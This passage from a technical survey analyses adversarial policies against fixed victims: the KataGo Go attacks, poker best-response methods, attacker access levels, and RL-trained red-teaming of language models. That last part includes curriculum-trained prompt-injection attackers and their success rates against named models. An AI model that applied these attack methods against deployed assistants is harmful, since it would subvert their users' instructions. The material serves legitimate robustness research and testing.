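| 1,000,000 | no | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | no | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 128 visits. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the standard error of the 72% is about six percentage points, and the drop from 82% could be due to chance. To finish the games with ten million visits, the researchers split the search over 1,024 parallel threads, which makes it somewhat weaker than a sequential search with the same number of visits.

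This attack took far more computation than the pass attack, about 14% of what went into KataGo. It used less than 2% as many games as KataGo's training, but the games late in the curriculum took a lot of computation because the victim searched so much. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against the restricted program with 4,096 visits.

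Search gives KataGo limited help because it relies on the same network that misjudges these positions. Until a line of play reaches the capture of the ring, the network still rates the position as winning for KataGo. A Go expert on the team picked ten lost games and identified the last position in each where KataGo could still have saved the game. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but it found a correct move in eight with 500,000. In five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, KataGo did not find the right move even with a billion.

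The attacker also seems to have adapted to victims that look further ahead. In games that an earlier version won against the weaker search, it captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save it. In games that the fully trained attacker won against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

Neither attacker is good at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat both of them. The cyclic attacker also played over 2,300 games against the public on a Go server and earned a novice's rank of about 17 kyu. Its search was at a disadvantage there because it still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have helped much, since the attackers do worse even against other versions of KataGo. Losing to novices is consistent with the theory, because training rewards the attacker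 only for beating one victim. These losses also show that the attacker did not win by becoming a stronger Go player than KataGo.

### How accurate the copy needs to be

The pass attacker trained only against victims without search. When KataGo searches with just 8 visits, its policy network no longer predicts its play exactly. Using S with 200 visits of its own, the attacker won 15.3% of games, down from 100%. Using R, which reruns the victim's 8-visit search at every predicted move, it won 87.8%. The attacker's network was the same in both tests, so the better predictions caused the higher win rate. R also uses more computation, but giving S more visits did not raise its win rate.

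Accurate predictions were not enough when the victim searched more. R won 8% of games against a victim using 16 visits, and the attack failed completely at 32 visits or more. Even a perfect model of the victim does not give it new weaknesses, and the attacker's value network still reflected games against a victim that didn't search.

The cyclic attacker needed a much less accurate model of the victim. It won 97.3% of games against a victim with 4,096 visits using S, which treats the victim as if it had no search at all. R brought no improvement at up to 128 victim visits, the highest number at which the researchers compared the two, because S was already winning nearly every game.

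The cyclic attacker's training probably explains this. Its search uses predicted replies only inside the tree, which is shallow at 600 visits, so wrong predictions distort only the next few moves. Beyond the tree, it relies on the value network, which learned from the results of real games against searching victims. An earlier version of the cyclic attacker, trained only against victims with up to 256 visits, did benefit from R.

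R may still help against victims that search very deeply. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, the attacker lost nine, five of them after a mistake in a winning position. The researchers replayed those five mistakes with R. Simulating the victim with 10 visits corrected two of them, 100 visits corrected three, and 100,000 visits corrected all five. They chose positions in which the method that uses less compute had failed, so R could only look better, and the test doesn't show how much it would raise the win rate. But simulating the victim with 100 visits adds only about 60,000 visits per move, compared with the victim's million.

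### Local best response in poker

Poker researchers were using the victim's probabilities to search for weaknesses before the attacks on KataGo. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response (LBR), which involves no training. LBR tracks the probability of each of the 1,326 two-card hands the victim might hold and updates them by Bayes' rule after every action. It then looks one action ahead, assuming that the victim may fold immediately but that otherwise nobody bets again and the players compare hands at the end.

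Folding is worth 0. If the pot holds $p$ chips, staying in costs $k$, and the chance of holding the better hand at the end is $w$, then calling is worth

$$w\,p - (1-w)\,k.$$

With $p = 3$ and $k = 1$, this is the calculation for the attacker with the queen in the earlier card game. Raising by $a$ chips is worth

$$f\,p + (1-f)\left[w'(p+a) - (1-w')(k+a)\right],$$

where $f$ is the probability that the victim folds and $w'$ is the chance of winning against the hands with which it would stay in. Suppose the pot is 100, calling is free and the attacker considers a bet of 100. If the victim folds 40% of the time and the attacker beats 45% of the remaining hands, the bet is worth $40 + 0.6\,(0.45 \times 200 - 0.55 \times 100) = 61$.

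LBR plays legal poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on what a best response would win. Lisý and Bowling applied it to leading no-limit Texas hold'em programs from an annual competition. In 2016, less than 24 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand separated the top three. LBR won more than 3,180 thousandths per hand from every competition program they tested, while a program that folded every hand would have lost only 750.

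The method is greedy, however, and its results depend heavily on the settings. Against a player who always calls, the best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything on a good hand, which wins about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won only 34 per hand because it bets everything as soon as its chance of winning exceeds one half. When the researchers allowed it only to check or call in the first two of the four betting rounds, it won 49.

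The bound can also be useless. One program distinguished every combination of cards but had learned to handle only a few bet sizes. When LBR was limited to those bet sizes, it lost 536 thousandths per hand to the program, although a true best response would have won 90. When LBR could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. The figure of 90 was therefore exact for the game with restricted bet sizes but far too low for real poker.

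### Approximate best response

LBR's assumption that nobody bets again makes sense only in poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a learned value network and a deeper tree search, so the method also works in other games. They call its estimate an approximate best response. Each simulation starts by drawing the victim's hidden cards, as described in the earlier section on hidden information. Further down the tree, the search draws the victim's moves from the victim's own policy and chooses the attacker's moves with a rule like the one in MCTS.

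In small games, the researchers could compare the attacker's winnings with those of an exact best response. In Leduc, a miniature poker game, the attacker won 98% as much as the best response against a player that moves at random, and 99% or 100% as much against four other simple players. Against players that approximate an equilibrium in seven small games, it won 94.9% to 99.9% as much.

Results varied more in larger games. In chess, the learned attacker earned only 90% of the maximum reward against a random player. In limit hold'em, it won 2.27 of the 2.33 big blinds available, or 97%, against the player that always calls, according to the version of the paper that Timbers and colleagues published in 2022.

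LBR won slightly more from the same player, 2.31, because that player does exactly what LBR assumes. The assumption is wrong for a player that moves at random, and against that player LBR won 5.69 big blinds, compared with 7.96 for the learned attacker and 8.80 for an exact best response.

Both methods have also faced Slumbot, which came second in the 2016 poker competition:

| Method | Winnings per hand, in thousandths of a big blind |
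|---|---|
| LBR, only folding or calling | 522 |
| LBR, 56 bet sizes from the start | 763 |
| approximate best response | 1,259 |
| LBR, 56 bet sizes, only in the last two rounds | 3,763 |
| LBR, four actions, only in the last two rounds | 4,020 |

Timbers and colleagues stress that their method beats LBR when LBR has no restrictions in the early rounds, and they regard those restrictions as tuning specific to poker. This is a fair comparison of general methods. But the largest lower bound is the most informative about how exploitable Slumbot is, and the learned attacker's bound was less than a third as large. The comparison is approximate because the learned attacker played a reconstruction of the 2016 program.

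Attackers can also approximate a best response without search. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained ordinary deep Q-networks against frozen copies of Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, with a separate attacker for each seat. According to the paper, a compact network was enough because the fixed opponents reduce the game to a stationary MDP. Such an attacker needs only games against the victim, while A-MCTS, LBR and approximate best response also need the victim's move probabilities.

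### AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues also attacked two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns Go by self-play. The versions differed in how their value networks were trained. During games, the victims ran 800 simulations per move, while the attacker's search predicted their moves from their policy networks alone, as in A-MCTS-S.

The attacker won about 20% of its games against one version and 40% against the other. The version that lost more often to the attacker won about 77% of the games between the two. Timbers and colleagues conclude that developers who choose between versions only by head-to-head results could deploy the more vulnerable one. In Lisý and Bowling's poker results, LBR likewise won more from Slumbot than from Act1, a program that Slumbot had beaten in competition.

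Training the attacker with a curriculum raised the AlphaZero estimates considerably. The attacker trained first against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. Timbers and colleagues report a resulting win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 simulations. On either reading, the earlier attackers that won 20% and 40% of their games were far from best responses. The difference between those two win rates may therefore reflect how well each attacker had trained, so it is weak evidence that one AlphaZero version is more exploitable than the other.

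## How much the attacker must know about the victim

An attacker that searches with a copy of KataGo can query the victim's network for its move probabilities in any position. The attacker that lay down in front of the runner could only play games and receive its reward. Researchers usually sort such cases into white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks, but their definitions differ.

### What "black-box" means

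*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), an early study of attacks on programs that play Atari games, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has access to the victim's policy network and black-box if it does not. Later papers use "black-box" for attackers with quite different powers:

- In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker has no information about the victim's policy and prepares its attack on a substitute.
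- In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker learns by playing against the victim and sees the victim's observations, but has no access to its policy network.
- Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, let the attacker send the victim any image and see which action comes back.
- In a language-model experiment in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, the attacker adds numbers directly to the victim's activations, the values that the layers of its network compute. The paper calls this attacker black-box because it cannot read the activations it changes.

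Wang and colleagues call their access to KataGo grey-box because they can evaluate the victim's network on any input but cannot see its weights. They point out that anyone who can run a copy of the victim has this access, whether the program is open-source or commercial. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* calls one of its attackers white-box, although that attacker sees only the victim's action probabilities and value estimate, which Wang and colleagues' grey-box attacker could also obtain.

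### Six levels of access

Listing what the attacker can obtain avoids the ambiguity. In this table, each level adds to the ones above it:

| What the attacker can obtain | What it can then compute | Attacks that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| nothing from this victim | an attack on some other victim, which may or may not transfer | substitute policies; the KataGo attack used on other Go programs |
| results of play | estimates of $Q(s,a)$ or of a policy gradient | Littman's challengers; the attack on the runner |
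| the victim's actions during play | estimates of $\pi_\nu$ and $Q(s,a,b)$ in the states that play reaches | Q-learning with counts of the opponent's moves; attackers that imitate the victim |
| an action for any input | estimates of $\pi_\nu$ in states that play has not reached | SEBA |
| action probabilities for any input | exact averages over the victim's actions; exact updates about hidden cards | A-MCTS, local best response, approximate best response |
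| weights and activations | gradients through the victim's network; the contents of its memory | PA-AD; attackers that read activations |

An attacker that can read the victim's action probabilities does not have to estimate them from many samples, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example. If the victim always takes the same action in a given state, one sample from that state gives the attacker the same information as the probabilities.

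### Rewards, observations and rules

Access to the victim's policy does not settle what else the attacker has to know.

| Attack | Needs the victim's reward? | Needs the victim's observations? | Needs the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| lying down in front of the runner | no, the game is zero-sum | no | no |
| maximising own return minus the victim's | yes | no | no |
| A-MCTS in Go | no, the game is zero-sum | yes, but both players see the board | yes, to search |
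| local best response in poker | no, the game is zero-sum | no, it considers every possible hand | yes, to search |
| SEBA | yes | yes, and it alters them | no, it learns a model of them |

Outside zero-sum games, an attacker that doesn't know the victim's reward can use a list of ways the victim could fail, as described earlier.

The victim's observations matter if the attacker wants to query or imitate the victim, because a policy is a function of what the victim sees. In poker, for example, an attacker that can evaluate the victim's policy still doesn't know which cards to input, because it can't see the victim's hand.

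The rules of the game matter for planning, because a search has to calculate the consequences of actions nobody has taken yet.

### The cost of a wrong model

Suppose the attacker plans with a slightly wrong model $\hat\pi$ of the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$. In every state, the total variation distance between $\hat\pi$ and $\pi_\nu$ (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at most $\delta$. All rewards lie between 0 and $R$.

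Take any fixed attacker policy. Let $V$ and $Q$ be its true values against the victim, and $\hat V$ and $\hat Q$ the values the attacker calculates with the model. Then

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \sum_a \pi_\alpha(a \mid s)\left[\sum_b \pi_\nu(b \mid s)\left(Q(s,a,b) - \hat Q(s,a,b)\right) + \sum_b \left(\pi_\nu(b \mid s) - \hat\pi(b \mid s)\right)\hat Q(s,a,b)\right].$$

Let $D$ be the largest difference between $V$ and $\hat V$ in any state. Once both actions are given, $Q$ and $\hat Q$ differ only in the value of the next state, so the first inner sum is at most $\gamma D$ in size. In the second, the model has shifted at most $\delta$ of probability between actions whose values lie between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, so that sum is at most $\delta R/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

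$$D \le \gamma D + \frac{\delta R}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad D \le \frac{\delta R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the amount of reward that a single wrong prediction can affect, and the other comes from the number of steps at which a prediction can be wrong.

An attacker that computes a best response to its model can do worse than a true best response by up to twice this amount, because it may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one.

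The bound is often too loose to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of $\delta = 0.01$, it is $100R$, the largest possible return. Reducing the error to 0.001 lowers the bound to $10R$.

*Imitating Opponent to Win* proves a related bound, with the same factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, for an attacker that trains against a victim slightly different from the intended one. However, the theorem compares the best returns available against the two victims, and doesn't bound the return of an attacker that trained against the wrong one. In the paper's own example, an attacker that trains against a victim who always plays rock learns to play paper, and loses every round if the victim switches to scissors. The best return is still the same against both victims, because each loses every round to the right reply.

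In a game that ends in a win or a loss, we can count wrong predictions directly. If two distributions are within $\delta$ of each other, it is possible to draw the model's move and the victim's real move together so that they differ with probability at most $\delta$. Suppose the victim makes 200 moves and the error is 1% on each. The chance of at least one wrong prediction is then

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

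The predicted game and the real one can end differently only if at least one prediction is wrong. When that happens, the attacker may expect a win and get a loss, or the reverse, so its estimate of its chance of winning can be wrong by up to 87 percentage points.

The real error may be far smaller, because most wrong predictions may not change who wins. If only one in fifty changes the winner, the same calculation gives $1 - 0.9998^{200}$, or about 4%.

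An attacker can also misjudge a policy's value without choosing a worse policy. In the two-state game from earlier, the victim plays $r$ in state Y with probability 0.9. An attacker that estimates this probability as 0.83 values the start of the game at 0.73 instead of 0.79. It still waits and then strikes, so it loses nothing. The bound would allow an error of 6.7 in this game, where no return can exceed 1.

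An attacker in a real game also sees the victim's actual move after each prediction and can plan again from there. An inaccurate model of the victim can weaken some attacks much more than others. In the attacks on KataGo, a model that ignored KataGo's search was good enough for the cyclic attacker but not for the pass attacker. If a few moves decide the game, a model's average error is a poor predictor of how much its errors weaken the attack.

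### Imitating the victim

An attacker that sees the victim's actions can learn a model of the victim while it trains. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, a third network, the imitator, learns to behave like the victim through generative adversarial imitation learning. A discriminator network learns to tell the imitator's behaviour from the victim's, and the imitator learns to fool it. At each step, the imitator predicts the victim's action $\tilde b$, and the attacker chooses its action from $\pi_\alpha(a \mid s, \tilde b)$.

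The paper calls this method APIL. A second version, E-APIL, also rewards the imitator for lowering the attacker's return, which biases the imitator's predictions towards actions that would hurt the attacker.

The researchers tested both versions on the four robot games that Gleave and colleagues had used, with 1,000 games for each figure. The table gives the percentage of games the attacker won:

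| Game | Ordinary opponent | Gleave and colleagues' attack | Own return minus the victim's | APIL | E-APIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28 | 48 | 80 | 85 | 89 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 | 56 | 68 | 58 | 67 |
| Sumo, humanoids | 7 | 22 | 36 | 73 | 72 |
| Sumo, ants | 39 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

APIL maximises its own return minus the victim's, so the right baseline is the attack with the same objective but no imitator. Compared with that baseline, adding the imitator doubled the win rate in sumo between humanoids and raised it by 5 to 9 points in Kick and Defend. In You Shall Not Pass, APIL did 10 points worse than the baseline and E-APIL did about as well. In sumo between ants, every trained attacker won less often than an ordinary opponent. These attackers mostly played for ties, and the imitator didn't help with those either, since all three attacks on the right of the table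 won or tied in 80% or 81% of games.

The imitator's prediction may help by giving the attacker information about the victim's body that it would otherwise lack. In these games, the attacker does not observe the velocities of the victim's joints, but the algorithm gives the imitator "the victim's current state". If the attacker saw the full state and the victim had no memory, the best response would depend only on the state, so a prediction computed from that same state could speed up learning but could not raise the best possible return. An attacker that received the victim's observations directly, with no imitator, would have been a useful comparison.

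The researchers also tested their trained attackers with all observations of the victim set to zero. In sumo between humanoids, the attackers with an imitator still won 69% and 66% of games, while the baseline without one fell from 36% to 1%. The attackers with an imitator therefore didn't depend on their own view of the victim. But the imitator could still see the victim, so its predictions may have replaced the missing observations.

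In You Shall Not Pass, the baseline attacker won 68% of games normally and 65% when blinded, so it hardly needed to see the runner. The published figures for Kick and Defend are identical with and without blinding for all five opponents. This is very unlikely in separate sets of 1,000 games and may be a copying error.

### Reading the victim's activations

*Red Teaming with Mind Reading* gives the attacker a view inside the victim's network. At each step, the attacker receives the state $s$ and a list of numbers $m(s)$ that the victim's network computes from it. The main experiment uses a simulated football game in which each agent controls a team of eleven. The researchers trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each, and then trained four kinds of attacker against them for another 50 million. The attackers differ only in what they see besides the state:

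- nothing, as a control;
- the victim's action probabilities and its value estimate;
- the activations of the last hidden layer;
- all of these together.

All three informed attackers learned faster than the control and finished with a better goal-based score. The two that saw activations did as well after 5 million steps as the control did after 50 million. Seeing only the probabilities and the value estimate helped less, though the improvement was statistically significant ($p \approx 0.006$).

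The researchers included the victim's action probabilities so that the attacker could anticipate the victim's next move in a game where both sides move at once. They included the victim's value estimate because it should be roughly minus the attacker's own value, which the attacker would otherwise have to learn from scratch. They included the activations as a general summary of how the victim represents the game.

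The argument about the value estimate is the weakest of these, because the victim learned its estimate against other opponents. KataGo's estimate, for example, was high in games it was about to lose. The negative of the victim's estimate may be a good initial estimate of the attacker's value, but it becomes less accurate as the attack improves.

Since $m(s)$ is a function of the state, an attacker that sees the state could in principle work it out. Access to $m(s)$ therefore cannot raise the best possible return, so the control's lower score after 50 million steps means that the control had not found a best response. If the victim has a memory, however, its activations could reveal something the attacker could not otherwise observe, and access to them could also raise the best possible return.

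These attackers never compute a gradient through the victim. The published algorithm needs only forward passes once training is over, although *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, lists a backward pass among the computations each attack requires.

The gain was smaller in an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model. The attacker saw a ten-token prompt, changed the model's activations in one layer, and received a reward if a classifier labeled the model's continuation toxic. Nine of the 18 attackers could also read the activations in that layer. Both groups did about equally well after 150,000 steps, but the informed attackers reached that level sooner. The paper reports a significant difference at 90,000 steps ($p \approx 0.002$). If the researchers chose that point after looking at the learning curves, the p-value overstates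 the evidence.

*White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman), an earlier workshop version of the work, also claimed that training against informed attackers makes simulated robots more robust. The later version found no clear improvement over training against uninformed ones.

### Fewer queries

Tenfold savings matter when the attacker cannot play as often as it likes. Huang and colleagues set out to reduce the number of queries for attacks that alter the images a victim sees. Their attacker learns a "shadow" Q-function for the victim under attack, using the target

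$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{b' \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid \hat s')}\,Q(\hat s', b'),$$

where $\hat s'$ is the altered image at the next step. This is the victim's expectation equation with the current attack in place, and the attacker can estimate it from sampled actions. A second network then learns to produce small image changes that lower the shadow value. A third, the world model, learns to predict the next image and reward, so that the attacker can practise on invented steps.

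On five control tasks in which simulated robots act from camera images, SEBA used 160,000 steps in the real environment and 800,000 queries to the victim. PA-AD and the trained attacker from 2021 used about 4 million of each and did less damage. In one running task, the victim's score fell from 859 to 2 under SEBA, to 147 under PA-AD and to 272 under the 2021 attacker. The researchers had to adapt both older methods to images, so the comparison may understate how well those methods can perform. On three Atari games, PA-AD did the most damage, though it queried the victim five times as often as SEBA and also used the victim's gradients.

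Without the world model, SEBA did about as much damage but needed 800,000 steps in the environment. It made 800,000 queries to the victim with or without the world model, because the victim still has to choose an action for every image the model generates. The method therefore suits an attacker who has a copy of the victim or an interface to it, but not one who can only encounter the robot in the physical world and so cannot find out how it would act on generated images.

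### Attacks from recorded data

An attacker might even work from recordings. In *Towards Robust Policy* (2024), the attacker is allowed to watch the victim for a short time at the start of deployment. It learns a Q-function from that record and uses it to choose noise to add to the victim's observations. The paper warns that a poorly learned Q-function misdirects the attack.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) describes an "offline dataset attack" on policies for surgical robots. The attacker computes a single image change in advance and adds it to every image the victim receives. The attacker doesn't need to query the victim while it is running, but does need its training data and weights, so "offline" here means that the attacker has the most access.

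*Red Teaming with Mind Reading* suggests learning a model of the victim from recorded play as future work. However, recordings of ordinary games show what the victim does in ordinary situations. The runner's training partners stood up and blocked, so a recording of their games would contain few, if any, blockers lying twisted on the ground. A model learned from it could match the runner almost perfectly throughout the recording and still be badly wrong in the situation the attack depends on. The bound above assumes a small error in every state, which an attacker can check with query access but not from recordings alone.

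### Transfer and secrecy

An attacker with no access to the victim has to practise on a substitute. According to *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, this often works badly for attacks on observations because the substitute's gradients do not match how the real victim makes its decisions, and because the attack overfits to the substitute.

Overfitting also affected the attacks on KataGo. For much of its training, the pass attacker won more than 90% of its games against both the newest KataGo network and an older one. As it kept training against the newest network, its win rate against the older one fell to about 22%.

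Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic attacker, without further training, against two other Go programs that play at a superhuman level:

| Victim | Search per move | Attacker's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 visits | 8 of 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts | 5 of 142 | 3.5% |

These rates, with standard errors of about 2 and 1.5 percentage points, are far below the 97.3% against KataGo. But even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the attacker loses to novices, so its thirteen wins are good evidence that the other programs share some of KataGo's weakness. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of its actual opponents.

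A Go expert on the team did much better after studying the attacker's games and learning to carry out the strategy without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest available on a public Go server. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be expected to beat anyone. The expert also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. According to Wang and colleagues, other players have since used the strategy against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

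The contrast suggests that the weakness transfers much better than the trained network that found it. The network had learned moves that work against KataGo's particular replies, while the expert understood the plan and could adapt it to whatever the opponent did. The expert was also a strong player, so these wins don't show how well a weaker player with the same plan would do.

Secrecy therefore gives a developer only partial protection. Keeping the weights private rules out gradients and activations, and hiding the action probabilities prevents searching with an exact copy. Limiting how many games each user can play is probably a bigger obstacle, because attackers that learn from play alone need millions of steps. None of these measures stops someone from developing an attack on an open-source program and then trying it on a closed one, the danger Wang and colleagues point out. The Go programs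 in these tests may be unusually similar, however, so the attack might transfer less well between systems with different designs or training.

Keeping a network's internals secret also hinders people who would report a weakness. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* argues that white-box attacks favour defenders, since developers always have access to their own networks and attackers usually do not. But an outside auditor who can only query the system has the same limited access as most attackers, and may miss flaws that the developer could find with a tenth of the training.

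## Frozen language models as victims

Developers attack their own language models to find faults, a practice called red teaming. The attacker is often another language model, trained by reinforcement learning. If the victim's weights stay fixed while the attacker learns, the attacker again faces an induced MDP.

### The conversation as a decision process

Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, write this MDP out. The state $s$ is the conversation so far, the attacker's action $a$ is its next message, and the victim's action $b$ is its reply. A scorer, usually another language model acting as a judge, rates how badly the victim failed, and its rating is the attacker's reward. The next state is the old conversation with the message and the reply added, so all the randomness comes from the victim:

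$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s,a) = \pi_\nu(b \mid s,a) \quad\text{for}\quad s' = (s,a,b),$$

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_b \pi_\nu(b \mid s,a)\left[R_\alpha(s,a,b) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*\big((s,a,b),a'\big)\right].$$

The transcript normally contains the victim's whole memory, so the attacker can see the augmented state. But developers often give a model instructions that the attacker can't see. If these instructions never change, they are part of $\pi_\nu$, but if they vary between conversations, they are a hidden part of the state, like an opponent's cards in poker.

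The usual sum of discounted rewards doesn't always match what testers measure. Jao and Lampinen train their value estimates on the discounted sum of the judge's scores, with $\gamma = 0.9$, but they report the highest score in each audit. Suppose one conversation scores 0.5 on each of three replies and another scores 0, 0 and 1. The discounted sums are about 1.36 and 0.81, so the first conversation has the higher value, although the second has the higher maximum score. Rewarding each reply only for how much it raises the highest score so far, without discounting, would remove the mismatch, because those rewards add up to the highest score.

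### One message or many

If the attacker sends only one message, there is no later state, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is just the expected score of message $a$. Many studies of prompt injection take this form. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants text in something the victim will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the victim follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The victim may then take many actions, but they all count as part of the attacker's single step.

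When an attack takes several messages, the attacker has to value a message that achieves nothing by itself but makes a later one more likely to succeed. *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) gives the whole conversation a reward of 1 if a classifier judges any reply harmful, and 0 otherwise. Every message in a successful conversation therefore gets credit, including any that contributed nothing.

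In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) score each message by the reply it receives, regardless of what happens later. This tells the attacker more precisely which message worked, but it gives a preparatory message no credit for what follows. In the two-state game from earlier, an attacker trained this way would strike immediately in X instead of waiting for Y. Bullwinkel and colleagues partly make up for this by also scoring how well the attacker's messages build on one another.

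### Messages and tokens

A language model writes a message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token, rather than the whole message, could count as an action. The value of an unfinished message is then the value of the best complete message that starts with it. Without discounting between tokens, both choices of action lead to the same best message. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ per token, a success at the end of a 200-token message would count for only 13% of its value, so the attacker would favour short messages.

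Training usually combines the token and message levels. The probability of a message is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the policy gradient adjusts each token's probability, but all the tokens share one score for the whole message or conversation. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes an attacker that acts only once per message. A small network takes the conversation as input and outputs a list of numbers, which steers a frozen language model as it generates the message.

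### Scoring attempts against a group

Many attackers of language models do without PPO's learned value function and use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead, which Guo and colleagues chose for exactly this reason. The attacker makes $K$ attempts at the same goal, and each attempt's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The group's mean is itself an estimate of $V^{\pi_\alpha}$ at the start of the conversation, so GRPO replaces the learned value function with a fresh sample.

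If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the attacker nothing about which attempts were better. The same happens if all eight succeed. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give the probability that a group contains both outcomes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, it is

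$$1 - (1-p)^K - p^K.$$

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of eight with no success | Groups of eight with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99.2% |

At a 1% success rate, the attacker would need groups of 69 attempts for half of the groups to contain a success. Larger groups don't change the average number of attempts per success, which stays at 100.

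The average success rate can also be misleading. If the attacker always succeeds on one goal in a hundred and never on the others, its average is 1%, but no group of attempts at the same goal contains both successes and failures.

A learned value function wouldn't solve this problem on its own. If the attacker has never succeeded, an accurate estimate of its value is zero everywhere, so every failure matches the estimate. Graded scores can help because they distinguish partial compliance from outright refusal.

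Attackers trained with GRPO also tend to repeat similar attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers against GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and the attacks transferred well to models the attackers had not been trained against. But the attacks became less varied during training, and two recent remedies didn't fix this. An attacker in an MDP has no need to randomise, which gives a theoretical reason to expect this loss of variety. A tester who wants to find many different faults therefore needs to reward variety or train several attackers.

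### Starting with weaker targets

Yin and colleagues trained a small, four-billion-parameter attacker to write prompt injections. It never succeeded when it trained directly against two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They then trained it against a series of increasingly resistant models, much as the attackers of KataGo had first trained against its early networks.

The attacker's success depended heavily on the order of its targets. After training against one weak model and then Luna, it broke Luna within ten attempts in 87.5% of test cases, compared with 1.4% when a different weak model came first. Yin and colleagues therefore check before each new stage that the frozen attacker already succeeds at least occasionally against the next target.

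The attacker that had finished its training against Terra got these results on a benchmark of simulated tasks:

| Target | Used in training? | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | yes | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | yes | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | no | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | no | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | 6.6% | 21.8% |
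| DeepSeek V4 Flash | no | 71.4% | 95.4% |

These models are all recent, so the results are more informative about current systems than most other results in this section. If every test case had been equally hard, an 18.3% success rate per attempt would have given about 87% within ten attempts. The actual rate was 45%, which shows that some attacks nearly always fail against Terra while others often succeed.

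The benchmark includes the group of tasks the attacker trained on, which raises the averages somewhat. Against Terra, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 58.3% of cases in that group, compared with 45.0% and 31.7% in the two groups it had not trained on. On a separate benchmark, the figure was 29.9%.

Attacks over several messages have transferred too. Guo and colleagues trained their attacker only against a model with one billion parameters, yet it succeeded an average of 81.5% of the time against twelve other models. Its targets included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4, which newer models have since replaced, so this figure doesn't measure how well current models would resist.

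### A value function read from the victim

Jao and Lampinen learn a value function by recording the victim's activations during each exchange and fitting a linear function that predicts the discounted sum of the judge's present and future scores. A search program keeps several conversations going, tries new messages in each, and continues those with the highest predicted value. The method needs access to the victim's activations, so it suits developers and testers of open models.

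They tested it on three sizes of Gemma 3, an open model family, with 18 kinds of bad behaviour. The highest judge score per audit, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.22 to 0.34 higher than with Petri, a widely used auditing tool, for the same number of tokens. Most of this gain came from the search, since keeping conversations at random raised the score by 0.15 to 0.24 and choosing them by predicted value added another 0.06 to 0.10. Having Claude Opus 4.8 choose them worked about as well but required 288 extra calls to that model per audit.

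One version of the value function averages over the continuations tried from each state, as in the Bellman expectation equation, and the other takes their maximum. The maximum is more optimistic than the Bellman optimality equation because each message has only one sampled reply. If two messages each succeed half the time, the state's optimal value is 0.5, but the better of the two sampled outcomes averages 0.75. The two versions performed almost equally, except on the smallest model, where the maximum did slightly better.

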